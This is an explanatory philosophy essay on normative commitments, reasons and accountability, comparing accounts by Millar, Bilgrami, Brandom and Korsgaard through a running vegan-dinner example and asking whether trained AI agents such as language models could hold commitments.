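# Normative commitments, responsiveness to reasons, and whether artificial agents can have them

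## What are reasons, norms and responsible agents?

A normative commitment is a status under which an agent ought to act or think in certain ways and is open to criticism if it does not. People take on such commitments when they make promises or adopt principles, and many philosophers hold that they also do so when they believe something. The study of these commitments is part of the theory of normativity, which deals with what people ought to do and think, regardless of what they actually do and think. Companies now deploy software that pursues goals with little supervision, and philosophers and engineers have started to ask whether norms could bind such software as they bind people.

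Suppose Ines has committed herself to avoiding animal products, and she declines the beef stew a friend serves her at dinner. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, uses the same commitment as an example and argues that the commitment is itself a reason for Ines to turn down food that contains animal products. Some philosophers doubt that commitments provide reasons in this way. Fleig-Goldstein also denies that the commitment is just a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Ines might occasionally eat the stew and still have her commitment, provided that she regards those occasions as lapses.

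### Reasons for acting

The fact that the stew contains beef counts against eating it, at least for Ines. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief (the wording goes back to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), such reasons help to determine what someone ought to do, and they are what a person deliberating well would pay attention to.

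A single normative reason rarely settles what someone ought to do. Philosophers call such reasons "pro tanto", Latin for "to that extent", because each one favours an action but can be outweighed by others. Ines has a reason to eat the stew, because her friend has spent the afternoon cooking and a refusal will hurt him. If the reason against eating outweighs the reason for it, she ought to decline. If neither outweighs the other, she may do either. Weight is an imperfect metaphor, since several philosophers have argued that reasons do not simply add up and that some pairs of reasons cannot be compared.

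Normative reasons can support beliefs too. If the packet on the kitchen counter lists beef fat as an ingredient, that is a reason for Ines to believe that the soup is unsuitable for her, whether or not she wants it to be.

A motivating reason is the consideration that an agent actually acts on. When Ines declines the stew because it contains beef, that fact is both a normative reason against eating it and her motivating reason for declining. But an agent can also do what normative reasons favour but be motivated by something else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, which is a normative reason to introduce it, but she introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

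Other facts explain an action without favouring it or having figured in the agent's thinking. Suppose the stew is made of mushrooms, which Ines has mistaken for beef. Her motivating reason for declining is the supposed fact that the stew contains beef. Since it doesn't, this cannot be a normative reason against eating it. But the fact that she believes it contains beef explains her refusal. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the same point with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so nothing justifies the killing. The fact that he believes she has explains it, and so does his jealousy, though he does not take his jealousy to count in favour of killing her.

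Some philosophers resist this last separation. For much of the late twentieth century, the usual view was that the reasons for which people act are their mental states, a belief paired with a desire, so Othello's believing would itself be his motivating reason. The main argument against that view is that people who deliberate mostly think about the world rather than their own minds. Ines, for example, normally wonders what is in the pot, not what she believes is in it.

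This distinction matters for machines because there are explanatory reasons for whatever a machine does. A car starts because someone turned the key, and every output of a computer program has an explanation of the same kind. The dispute is over whether any consideration is ever a motivating reason for the program.

Two disagreements about normative reasons also bear on that matter. One is about whether a person's reasons depend on what she knows or reasonably believes. Suppose that the friend's vegetable soup contains beef stock, and that Ines could not have known. Objectivists hold that she still had a reason not to eat it, since reasons depend on the facts. Perspectivists hold that a fact bears on what she ought to do only if she knows or reasonably believes it. Here "normative reason" is used in the objectivist sense, so that we can speak of a reason that an agent has missed.

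The other disagreement is about what makes a fact a reason. On desire-based views, a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps explain how the action would get her something she desires. On value-based views, the action has to serve something good, regardless of what she wants. A third view is that the notion of a reason is too basic to explain. The disagreement matters for machines because, on a simple desire-based view, a being without desires has no reasons for action to respond to.

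### Norms, and the difference between conforming and following

A norm is a standard by which people can judge conduct or thought correct or mistaken. Norms differ from regularities. Dropped stones regularly fall, but a stone that didn't fall would not have made a mistake.

Ines's dinner involves at least three kinds of norm. A moral norm against causing needless suffering may well have led her to give up animal products. A rational norm requires her intentions to fit together. If she intends to avoid meat and believes that the stew is meat, then also intending to eat it is a mistake in reasoning, whether or not eating meat is wrong. And in many places, a conventional norm is that guests eat what the host serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses greetings as its example of convention. In some countries it is correct to shake hands on first meeting someone, and in others to kiss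 them on both cheeks. Such conventions could easily have been different, but they give people reasons while they hold.

A second guest, Tom, turns down meat, eggs and dairy because he has never liked their taste. He conforms to the norm that Ines follows, and over a year of dinners the two of them might refuse exactly the same dishes. But the norm doesn't influence Tom's choices. If a manufacturer produced a cheese that he liked, he would eat it without hesitation or regret. Ines checks ingredients because of the norm, and if she found out that she had eaten beef stock, she would think that something had gone wrong.

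A person can also follow a norm and still break it, as Ines does when she eats the soup with the hidden stock. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that conformity is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It is not necessary, because people hold someone responsible for violating a norm precisely when that person has not conformed to it. It is not sufficient, because the action must stand in the right relation to the agent as well as to the norm, and Tom's refusals do not. According to Fleig-Goldstein, engineers currently aim at conformity, for instance when they build self-driving cars that obey traffic law.

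For many purposes conformity is enough. A pedestrian, for example, has good reason to prefer a car that reliably stops at red lights to a driver who is sincerely committed to stopping but often fails. The difference between Ines and Tom matters mainly in unfamiliar situations, where a habit that used to match the norm may no longer do so, and after a failure, when we need to know whether there is anyone to hold to account.

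### Accountability and the reactive attitudes

Accountability means being a fitting target of blame, praise and demands for justification. *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, is its most influential modern treatment. Strawson started from how people feel towards one another in ordinary dealings. If someone treads on my hand by accident, he observed, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt will provoke a certain kind of resentment. Similarly, Ines may be upset if her friend put beef stock in the soup at dinner because he picked up the wrong packet, but she will resent it if he did it to trick her because he finds her principles silly.

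Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show in their actions. Onlookers and wrongdoers can have corresponding attitudes. Another guest who learns of the trick may feel indignant on Ines's behalf, and the friend may feel guilty. Strawson thought that all these attitudes reflect a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard.

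People withdraw these attitudes either by excusing an act or by exempting an agent. An excuse, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", shows that the injury did not express ill will. Resentment of that injury lapses, but others can still demand regard from the person who caused it. An excuse differs from a justification, which would show that the act was the right thing to do. An exemption would apply if the friend's four-year-old had dropped the stock cube into the pot. Ines would not look for an excuse, because she never took the child to be fully answerable. People adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards agents they exempt, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. He wrote that one can talk to such an agent and even negotiate, but one "cannot reason with him".

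Strawson admitted that this contrast was crude and qualified it with the case of children. Parents treat a young child partly as something to train and partly as someone to reason with, and the balance shifts toward reasoning as the child grows. So even among human beings, accountability comes in degrees and develops gradually.

Strawson was answering the old worry that nobody is responsible for anything if every action has prior causes. He replied that people exempt a small child or a deluded person because that person is incapable, for now, of ordinary adult relationships, not because they have concluded that the behaviour had causes. If he is right, the fact that a machine's behaviour is the product of its programming is a poor argument against holding the machine accountable. A better argument would have to name the capacity that the machine lacks. But Strawson wrote about human beings,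 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from his view that only persons can be proper recipients of the reactive attitudes. This leaves open whether anything other than a human being could count as a person in this sense.

Responsibility depends on whether anger at something is fitting, not just on whether people feel it, since people also get angry at printers. Fleig-Goldstein offers a first sketch of when anger is fitting, in terms of commitments. An agent committed to a norm deserves praise for complying with it and, at first sight, blame for violating it. A system without the commitment merely conforms when it complies, and is incompetent rather than accountable when it violates the norm. This last claim suits faulty machines better than people. Most people would blame a thief who has never cared about other people's property, and so has no commitment to respecting it, presumably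 because he could have had one. Lacking the capacity for commitments is a more plausible ground for exempting an agent from blame than lacking a particular commitment.

Agents who are exempted from responsibility also lose privileges. In an example Fleig-Goldstein borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a driver who pleads incompetence may escape the speeding fine but will lose the licence.

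Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who are fitting targets of blame, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, and the cow was too, if Ines is right about animals. Fleig-Goldstein notes an argument by Robert Long and colleagues that near-future AI systems might become moral patients, with interests that deserve consideration, even if nobody could hold them accountable for anything. The questions about commitment, however, concern moral agency, which is the more demanding status.

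### Artificial agents and language models

An artificial agent is a built or trained system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. Self-driving cars and language models that can use tools are clear examples, while a thermostat is a borderline case. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it, and they adjust the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a vegan's blog post and a butcher's advertisement.

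Developers turn such a model into a useful assistant by training it further, commonly on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, but the content of the context window changes from one use to the next. The context window is the limited stretch of text the model can take into account at once, and it holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this text enters the context window and influences what follows. In tool use,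 surrounding software carries out some of the model's outputs as commands, such as a web search or a purchase, and adds the results to the context window.

Suppose that Ines has such a system do her shopping and instructs it to buy nothing that comes from an animal. Because of her instruction and its training, it will probably pass over the beef, as she does. But Tom passes over the beef too, and his case shows how little we can conclude from that behavior. We still need to ask what a normative commitment requires of whoever has it, and whether a system that people have built and trained can meet that requirement. The second answer depends heavily on the first. If a commitment required reliable refusal, a great many machines would qualify, but if it required felt guilt, there might be none that did.

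## How does a commitment differ from a habit or a tendency?

Tom has a habit of refusing meat, eggs and dairy. A full description of the habit would cover what he refuses, how reliably and in what circumstances. The same kind of description of Ines would omit that she ought to refuse these things, given her commitment. Alan Millar, Akeel Bilgrami, Robert Brandom and Christine Korsgaard each explain what such a description omits, and their accounts require quite different things of the person with the commitment.

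The word "commitment" has several uses. Schaab (2019) calls a commitment rational when one attitude commits a person to another. For example, believing that you ought to do something commits you to intending to do it. A promise creates a moral commitment. An internal commitment is dedication to something, such as a career in philosophy. Ines's dedication to avoiding animal products is an internal commitment. But if she intends to bake a vegan cake, she also has a rational commitment to leave out the butter, no matter how little she cares about the cake.

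### Millar on beliefs, intentions and practices

Rational commitments are central to the account Millar gave in *Understanding People* (2004) and summarised in *Symposium on Understanding People* (Pedrini, Millar and colleagues, 2007), a collection of papers on the book. Commitments in his sense concern what people ought to do, whether or not they have resolved to do it.

Suppose Ines believes that all her friend's soups contain beef stock, and that tonight's starter is one of his soups. It seems natural to say that she ought to believe that the starter contains beef stock. Millar sees two problems with this. One of her beliefs may be crazy, in which case she should perhaps drop it instead of drawing conclusions from it. Her beliefs also imply infinitely many propositions, and nobody could believe them all.

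His solution relies on verdicts. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or suspend judgement on it. Believing p and q commits her to believing r in the sense that she ought not to combine those beliefs with a verdict on r other than belief. Ines can discharge her commitment either by concluding that the starter contains beef stock or by giving up one of the beliefs that imply it. If the question never occurs to her, she gives no verdict and so does not violate her commitment. It is disputable whether she violates a commitment when she rejects an implication too remote for her to see.

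Intentions work similarly. Intending to do something commits a person to doing whatever is in fact necessary for it. She can discharge that basic commitment by taking the necessary steps or by abandoning the intention. Her beliefs about what is necessary create further, derivative commitments, which may clash with the basic one. If Ines wrongly believes that her cake needs a certain margarine, and the margarine contains whey, she has a derivative commitment to buy it and a basic commitment to leave it out. According to Millar, the basic commitment explains the derivative one, because people go by their beliefs about means in order to find means that will work.

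People also incur commitments by taking part in practices, which Millar defines as essentially rule-governed activities. Nobody can play football without being subject to its rules. By contrast, someone who walks across a park may be subject to the park authority's rules, but she could have taken the same walk if the authority had never existed. Participants in a practice ought not to keep taking part without following its rules. They can meet this requirement by withdrawing, and perhaps should withdraw if the rules are silly or objectionable. Some practices have no explicit rules. If one of several flatmates says during a discussion of chores that he will buy the food, the others treat this as an undertaking and will think it appropriate to censure him if he comes home without food or an excuse. Promising has the same structure, though a promiser usually needs the other person to release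 him.

Millar holds that the commitments of belief and intention come with the belief or intention itself, not from the rules of a practice. A practice governs how English speakers use the word "vegan", but someone who has never heard the word can still have the concept, and its logic will commit her to the same conclusions. Coming to believe that it is raining doesn't involve joining a practice either. So a hermit who had withdrawn from every practice would still have commitments.

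Millar's main opponent is the dispositionalist, who holds that beliefs and intentions are tendencies comparable to the fragility of a glass. Suppose Sally intends to buy her brother a present. The dispositionalist has to explain why that commits her to taking the necessary steps. Citing a principle that anyone who intends an end has such a commitment only raises the question of why the principle holds. When asked why killing is wrong, moral philosophers can point to something of value, such as the general good or the respect owed to persons. Millar finds nothing comparable to point to if Sally's intention is just a bundle of tendencies. She won't get the present unless she takes the steps, but he thinks this has practical significance for her only because she is already committed.

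Millar supports this by comparing intentions with character traits. An irritable man could observe his own irritability with detachment, perhaps to write a short story about it, even if doing so might be foolish. It is much harder to make sense of someone who thinks "I intend to travel" but treats it as an open question whether that intention requires anything of her. In Millar's view, people who ascribe a current intention to themselves thereby endorse it and the commitment it brings. He concludes that intending is like promising, because nobody fully understands either without accepting that it commits people to something.

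One objection is that people often wonder about their own intentions. A traveller who has booked her flights and had her vaccinations may doubt whether she should go, or whether she will. Millar replies that a wavering intention is still an intention. The traveller is asking whether to keep it, or whether she will have the energy to carry it out, which differs from keeping the intention while doubting that it requires anything.

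I think a dispositionalist would do better to answer that having an intention consists partly in a tendency to treat the matter as settled.

The detached traveller would then lack the intention, and no "ought" would be needed to explain why. But this answer doesn't explain why Sally is making a mistake, and not just behaving untypically, if she keeps her intention but never goes near a shop. Millar's argument is stronger on that point. It shows that ascribing an intention to someone has normative consequences, although the intention might still consist in a natural state of her brain.

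### Bilgrami on failing and trying again

Sally's case concerns what she ought to do next, while *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (Bilgrami, 2010), a summary of Bilgrami's 2006 book, looks at what happens after someone has failed. He observes that words such as "desire" and "belief" can refer to either a disposition or a commitment. Ines's desire for cheese may be an urge, which is a disposition. Her desire to avoid cheese is a commitment, because she thinks she ought to act on it. Similarly, a belief can be a tendency to behave as if something were true, or a commitment to whatever follows from it.

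Failure affects tendencies and commitments differently. If a powder repeatedly fails to dissolve in clean, warm water, a chemist will doubt that it is soluble. The conditions have to be suitable, since a glass packed in foam is fragile even if it survives a fall. But Ines can lapse often, even when nothing stops her from refusing, and still have her commitment. Bilgrami holds that to have it, she must be ready to accept criticism for her failures, if she becomes aware of them, and to try to do better. She might try by cultivating the right dispositions, for instance by staying away from the pizzeria until her craving fades.

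Bilgrami applies this to self-deception. A man might sincerely say that he believes his health is fine, while his friends can see that he is anxious about it. Bilgrami thinks the man has the belief he avows, as a commitment, and also an inconsistent belief that he is unaware of. He rejects the simplest explanation, which is that the man is wrong about what he believes. The anxious behaviour shows that the man isn't living up to his commitment, not that he lacks it. Bilgrami argues that only the man's readiness to accept criticism and do better could establish that his avowal is sincere, and that this same readiness is what gives him the commitment.

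Bilgrami's account limits how easily someone can have a commitment by requiring a readiness to accept criticism and try to change. On this account, a man who eats steak every night and has no tendency to refuse it could still be committed to a vegan diet, but only if he has this readiness. If his friends challenge him for twenty years and he never tries to change, he is not committed to the diet, even if he apologises each time.

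A critic could reply that this readiness is just a more complicated disposition. Bilgrami allows that second-order dispositions may play a part in commitments, but he denies that commitments reduce to them. Someone who has never taken heroin, but would develop a strong tendency to seek it after a few doses, has a disposition to acquire a disposition but no commitment to heroin. Even if, once addicted, he would search harder after a day without the drug, he still wouldn't have a commitment, because he wouldn't regard that day as a failure for which he deserved criticism. A commitment requires a readiness to treat lapses as failures, which is hard to describe without mentioning what the person ought to have done.

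Bilgrami also holds that people must know their own commitments, since nobody can try to live up to a commitment she doesn't know she has. Calvin Normore, commenting on the book in the same symposium, objects that he seems to have commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but doesn't acknowledge. Bilgrami answers by separating a person's commitments from what she is committed to. Ines's principles may commit her to avoiding gelatine, but this isn't one of her commitments until she acknowledges it. Bilgrami adds that it would be unjustified to resent people for failing to live up to everything their beliefs commit them to.

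This reply depends partly on terminology, as Bilgrami more or less admits when he calls his use of the word restrictive. His original argument also seems to prove less than he wants. It shows that Ines must know of her commitment by the time she tries to honour it. But if being ready to try is enough for having a commitment, she could perhaps learn of the commitment and of her failure at the same time.

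His most ambitious claim is that commitments can't be reduced to natural facts. He adapts the British philosopher G. E. Moore's argument about goodness. Ines could know all about her dispositions and still ask, "I have all these dispositions to refuse cheese, but ought I to refuse it?" This is a real question, whereas "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is not. So a statement about her commitment doesn't mean the same as a statement about her dispositions.

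A commitment might still be identical to a set of dispositions in the way that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover. To rule this out, Bilgrami draws on the German logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who denies that water is H2O lacks information but isn't contradicting himself. Frege's followers explain this by saying that "water" has a sense, roughly a way of thinking about the stuff, as well as a reference, the stuff itself. Someone who denies that a commitment is a set of dispositions is equally consistent, so the term for the commitment must have a sense too. If this sense expresses a non-natural property, the reduction fails. If it expresses a natural one, the reduction becomes a claim about meaning, and Moore's question applies again.

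Thomas Baldwin, the symposium's other commentator, thinks this argument conflates two claims, because a person may think of a natural property in non-natural terms. Bilgrami replies, using a criterion he takes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that we should accept the properties expressed by any terms we can't do without. But a naturalist can agree that we can't do without normative terms and still hold that they describe natural states, so Baldwin seems to have the stronger argument. Even if he is right, Ines's commitment wouldn't be a habit like Tom's. It would be a natural state that includes a readiness to recognise and correct failures, and it would be an open question which beings, biological or artificial, could be in such a state.

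The account also covers only some mental states. Baldwin points out that "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is incoherent, while "I want another cigarette, but I'm not going to have one" makes sense. He infers that only endorsed desires involve commitments, and Bilgrami says that this was his view all along. Dorit Bar-On, in a review of *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, restricts the account further, to beliefs and desires that serve as reasons for action. This excludes states that adults may share with animals and young children, such as simply wanting a piece of fruit.

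### Brandom on keeping score

On both Millar's and Bilgrami's accounts, someone who lived alone could have commitments. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains commitments through how speakers treat one another in conversation. He rejects the idea that following a norm is just behaving regularly, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. Tom's refusals so far fit both "never eat cheese" and "never eat cheese before next March". Whatever he does in March will fit one of these patterns, so the patterns alone can't show that he has made a mistake.

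Responding reliably is not the same as making a commitment. A trainer could teach a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it saw something red, and the parrot might become as reliable as a person. But a person who calls a tomato red is also committed to saying that it is coloured and that it is not green all over, while nobody holds the parrot to either claim.

Brandom describes conversation using two statuses. A commitment is something a speaker's claims bind her to, and an entitlement is her right to claim it. Speakers often have entitlement by default, and keep it until someone raises a good challenge. An assertion commits the speaker to the claim and its consequences, lets others repeat the claim on her authority, and makes her responsible for defending it. Each participant keeps a running record of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own, and Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

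Suppose Ines's friend has made soup and tells her that he used the stock cubes from the blue packet in his kitchen. Ines has read the packet's label, which lists beef fat, but he hasn't noticed this. On his own score, he is committed to the claim that he used those cubes, and entitled to it because he did the cooking. Ines scores him the same way, and can now repeat the claim on his authority. Combined with what she knows about the packet, his claim also implies that the soup contains beef fat, so on her score, but not his, he is committed to that too.

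He then says that the soup is vegan. On his own score, he now has two commitments and is entitled to both. On Ines's score, he is committed to the claims that the soup is vegan and that it contains beef fat. Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, so she treats him as entitled to neither. She can still believe herself that the soup contains beef fat, because she hasn't accepted that it's vegan.

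In the third move, Ines tells him that the cubes in the blue packet contain beef fat. Both add this to her commitments, and if he challenges her she will have to defend it, perhaps by fetching the packet. If he accepts her word, he inherits her entitlement to the claim and can see the conflict already on her score. He then withdraws his claim that the soup is vegan, and their scores agree again.

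After his first remark, the friend had no tendency to conclude that the soup contained beef fat, and he would have denied it if asked. Ines still considered him committed to it. Bilgrami would say that he was committed to this conclusion but that it wasn't yet one of his commitments. Brandom similarly distinguishes the commitments people acknowledge from those they undertake without realising it, but he counts both as commitments.

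Brandom's critics ask whose score is correct. If being committed just means that other people treat you as committed, a whole community could never be wrong about it. If it means that they would be correct to treat you so, the account explains one norm by another. Brandom accepts the second option and doesn't try to build norms out of non-normative behaviour. He also denies that any score is final, including the community's. Ines distinguishes what her friend acknowledges from what follows from his claims, and he can draw the same distinction about her, for instance if the manufacturer has printed the wrong label. This answers the worry about infallible communities, but Brandom's account doesn't define commitment in terms of tendencies.

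### Korsgaard on governing oneself

Brandom's friend could acquire a commitment without reflecting on it, but the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that an agent's commitments come from reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and later essays, she says that humans are capable of normative self-government, which means they can ask whether the ground on which they are inclined to believe or do something is a good reason, and then believe or act accordingly.

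Suppose Ines smells pizza and wants some. She can notice that she is inclined to eat it because it smells good, and ask whether that justifies eating it. If she decides that it doesn't, given how the cheese was produced, she can refuse for that reason. She can question her beliefs in the same way. She may feel inclined to believe that the cheese is vegan because she would like it to be, and then realise that this is no evidence. A hungry dog might be quite clever about getting the pizza, but on Korsgaard's view it doesn't ask whether its hunger is a good reason to eat.

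Korsgaard connects such answers with practical identities, her term for descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. If being a vegan is one of Ines's practical identities, some considerations will count as reasons for her, and acting against them will threaten her sense of who she is. Tom could describe his diet in the same words without valuing himself as a vegan.

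Korsgaard's account concerns a capacity to reflect, which a person can have without always exercising it. Requiring constant reflection would be implausible, since after some years Ines probably walks past the cheese counter without a thought, just as Tom does. But if someone asked her why she never buys cheese, or if a cheese made without milk appeared on the counter, she could ask whether her practice was still justified and change it if not. A commitment can therefore operate through habits, provided that they remain open to this kind of review.

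A more serious objection is that people may not be able to bind themselves at all. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a response printed in *The Sources of Normativity*, drew on Thomas Hobbes's idea that whoever can bind himself can also release himself. If Ines makes her own law, she can apparently repeal it when she smells the pizza. Korsgaard replied that a person who makes an exception whenever she is tempted hasn't really willed anything, because nothing would distinguish her decisions from the effects of her strongest desire. This is a good reply to repeal on a whim, but it doesn't rule out Ines giving up being a vegan after careful thought. Whether her commitment gives her a reason to refuse the pizza until then is a further question.

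The four accounts disagree most about how much the holder of a commitment has to know and do, as the following comparison shows.

| Account | How a commitment arises | What its holder must be able to do | Whether the holder must know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millar | By believing or intending something, promising, or taking part in a practice | Have attitudes that the commitment helps to regulate, or take part in the practice | Not every implication, but intentions work partly through their holder's recognising them |
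| Bilgrami | By having a belief or desire that is itself an "ought" for its holder | Accept criticism for failures and try to do better | Yes |
| Brandom | By making or accepting claims among people who keep score | Give and ask for reasons, and keep score on oneself and others | No, since claims have consequences that the speaker may not see |
| Korsgaard | By endorsing a ground for belief or action on reflection | Ask whether the ground is a good reason and regulate oneself by the answer | She must at least be able to bring the ground to mind |

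## Does being committed to something give an agent a reason to do it?

When Ines smells the pizza, the way its cheese was produced may already give her a good reason to refuse it. Fleig-Goldstein holds that her commitment is also a reason. In his view, something counts as a normative commitment only if it supplies a reason, and a responsible agent must respond to such reasons. He cites Millar's *Understanding People* in support.

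In the summary of his book that Pedrini and colleagues published, Millar writes that commitments rest on reasons. Sally's commitment to taking the steps needed to get her brother's present rests on an ideal of rationality, which is to avoid keeping an intention while never taking the necessary means. He calls this an ideal because people can fall short of it without being irrational, for example when they don't know what the necessary means are. The ideal gives Sally a reason not to keep her intention while doing nothing about it. This isn't yet a reason to go to the shop, since she could also satisfy the ideal by giving up on the present.

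Millar makes a separate claim closer to Fleig-Goldstein's. He thinks that an intention gives a person a reason to take the means to carrying it out, because it gives the action a point. If he asks his wife whether they have any reason to go into town, and she answers that he said he would cook fish that evening, her answer makes sense. He concludes that his intention has given them a reason to go. Even foolish and perverse intentions supply such reasons, in his view, but these reasons don't justify anything, because a justification would have to show at least that there was nothing wrong with the action.

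So Millar distinguishes commitments from reasons. He holds that intentions bring both commitments and weak reasons, and other philosophers have attacked the claim about weak reasons.

### The bootstrapping objection

The American philosopher Michael Bratman discussed the main objection in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). It concerns "bootstrapping", or pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. The following case adapts one from *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*. Rupert's wealthy aunt has left him all her money, and on Monday night he forms the intention to poison her. He has no poison in the house. If commitments are reasons, we can argue as follows:

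1. Rupert intends to poison his aunt.
2. Anyone who intends an end is committed to taking the necessary means.
3. Buying poison is a necessary means.
4. So Rupert is committed to buying poison.
5. A commitment to do something is a reason to do it.
6. So Rupert has a reason to buy poison.

Rupert had no reason to buy poison on Monday morning. Since then he has only made up his mind, and it is hard to believe that this could give him a reason to buy it.

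A defender of step 5 can answer, roughly as Millar does, that the reason is only pro tanto and that the aunt's life far outweighs it. But the objection applies to harmless intentions too. Paul Noordhof, one of Millar's critics in the symposium, borrows an example of someone who intends to slap himself on the thigh but has no reason to. Nothing here outweighs a reason to do it, yet it still seems wrong that his intention has given him one.

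A small reason can also change which option is better. Suppose Ines is choosing an evening class, and the reasons for Spanish have a total weight of 7 and those for pottery 6. She misjudges them and decides on pottery. If deciding adds a weight of 2, pottery now has 8, so her mistaken decision has made it the better choice. Reducing the added weight to 0.5 would prevent this in her case, but not in cases where the original weights were closer.

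Beliefs raise the same problem. Every proposition implies itself, so if believing something were a reason to believe whatever it implies, anyone who believed the soup was vegan would thereby have a reason to believe that it was, and no belief would lack support.

In the fish example, Millar's wife may be pointing to whatever is good about having fish for dinner, or reminding him of what his plan involves. He could reply that he has changed his mind and would rather have eggs. There would then be no reason to go into town, though he wouldn't have outweighed any reason to go. Intentions can also affect reasons indirectly. If Ines is going to bake her cake, buying margarine will help produce it, whereas last week the margarine would have gone off in the fridge. But her reason to buy the margarine comes from the value of the cake, and killing the aunt has no value that could give someone a reason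 to get the poison.

### Wide and narrow scope

In *Normative requirements* (1999), the philosopher John Broome proposed a way to keep the commitment and avoid the conclusion. He argued that correct reasoning depends on requirements that philosophers had confused with reasons. The confusion shows up in two ways of reading a sentence such as "if you intend the end, you ought to intend the means". Let E stand for "you intend the end", M for "you intend the means", and O for "you ought to make it true that".

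- Narrow scope: E → O(M). If you intend the end, then you ought to intend the means.
- Wide scope: O(E → M). You ought to make it true that, if you intend the end, you intend the means.

In the narrow-scope form, "ought" applies only to the means. Rupert intends the end, so we can infer that he ought to intend to buy the poison. In the wide-scope form, "ought" applies to the whole conditional, which Rupert can make true in three ways.

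| Rupert intends to kill his aunt | Rupert intends to buy poison | Wide-scope requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met |
| Yes | No | Broken |
| No | Yes | Met |
| No | No | Met |

On Monday night Rupert intends to kill his aunt but doesn't intend to buy the poison he needs. He can resolve this by deciding to buy the poison or by dropping his plan to kill her. Either would satisfy the wide-scope requirement, but morality forbids intending the killing whether or not he intends to buy the poison, so he ought to drop the plan. To derive O(M), that he ought to intend to buy the poison, from the wide-scope requirement O(E → M), we would need O(E), that he ought to intend the killing. The fact that he does intend it isn't enough.

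Millar's commitments have this wide-scope shape, and he acknowledges that they resemble Broome's requirements. He can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 of the argument about Rupert, provided that "committed to buying poison" in step 4 means only that Rupert ought not to keep his intention without ever buying any. Step 5 then fails, because a reason to avoid a combination is not a reason to avoid it in one particular way.

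The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that the wide-scope form sometimes allows too many ways to resolve a conflict. Suppose that Ines believes she ought to give blood but doesn't intend to. The wide-scope form lets her resolve this by either forming the intention or dropping the belief. But it would be irrational to drop the belief just because she doesn't intend to give blood. Kolodny concluded that the requirement applies only to the intention.

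Noordhof has a good reply on the wide-scope side. Dropping the belief looks unacceptable because we assume that Ines has evidence for it, such as a shortage of donors. The requirement allows her either to drop the belief or to form the intention, and her evidence rules out dropping the belief. Noordhof also describes a case without such evidence, in which a married woman with a job can see no reason why she ought to do 80 per cent of the housework but can't shake off the belief that she ought to. As long as she has the belief, she will be incoherent unless she also intends to do the work, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to do it.

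### Is there a reason to be coherent?

The wide-scope form still contains an "ought", so we can ask whether people have any reason to be coherent. Broome's *Is rationality normative?* (2007) distinguished three possible answers. The strongest is that you ought to do whatever rationality requires of you, because rationality requires it. A weaker answer is that the requirement is always a reason, though other reasons may outweigh it, for instance if having contradictory beliefs would prevent a war. The weakest is that there is always some reason to do what rationality requires, although the requirement itself may not be that reason. Broome admitted that he used to assume the strongest answer whenever he wrote "you ought not to have contradictory beliefs", but he now found no good argument even for the weakest.

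One popular argument assumes that being rational is just responding correctly to reasons. Broome objects that if a piece of fish contains salmonella, that is a reason not to eat it, but someone with no evidence of the salmonella can eat it without being irrational. If rationality instead consists in responding to the reasons people *believe* they have, the argument no longer shows that they have a reason to do what rationality requires, since people can believe in reasons that don't exist.

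Another argument is that coherence is useful because coherent people tend to get more of what they ought to get. This may well be true in general, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to be coherent on every occasion. If nobody can talk Rupert out of his plan to poison his aunt, the best outcome for her is that he is incoherent, and keeps intending to kill her but never buys the poison.

Kolodny went further than Broome and concluded that there is no reason to be coherent as such. He explained the requirement's apparent force by how things look to the person subject to it. When Ines believes she has conclusive reason to give blood, it will seem to her that she has a reason to intend to. Telling her she is being irrational draws her attention to that apparent reason. Any force the criticism has for her comes from the reasons she thinks she has, which may not be real.

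*Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* makes a related proposal, that incoherent people have always failed to respond correctly to some ordinary reason. If someone intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary but doesn't intend the means, then either she shouldn't have the intention, or she shouldn't have the belief, or she should intend the means. This fits Rupert, who should never have intended to kill anyone. Ines's case is harder to explain. Suppose she intends to bake her cake today and believes that she needs margarine, but doesn't intend to get any. Something has gone wrong, but she was free to intend to bake the cake or not, her belief is true, and she has no duty to buy margarine unless her intention created one.

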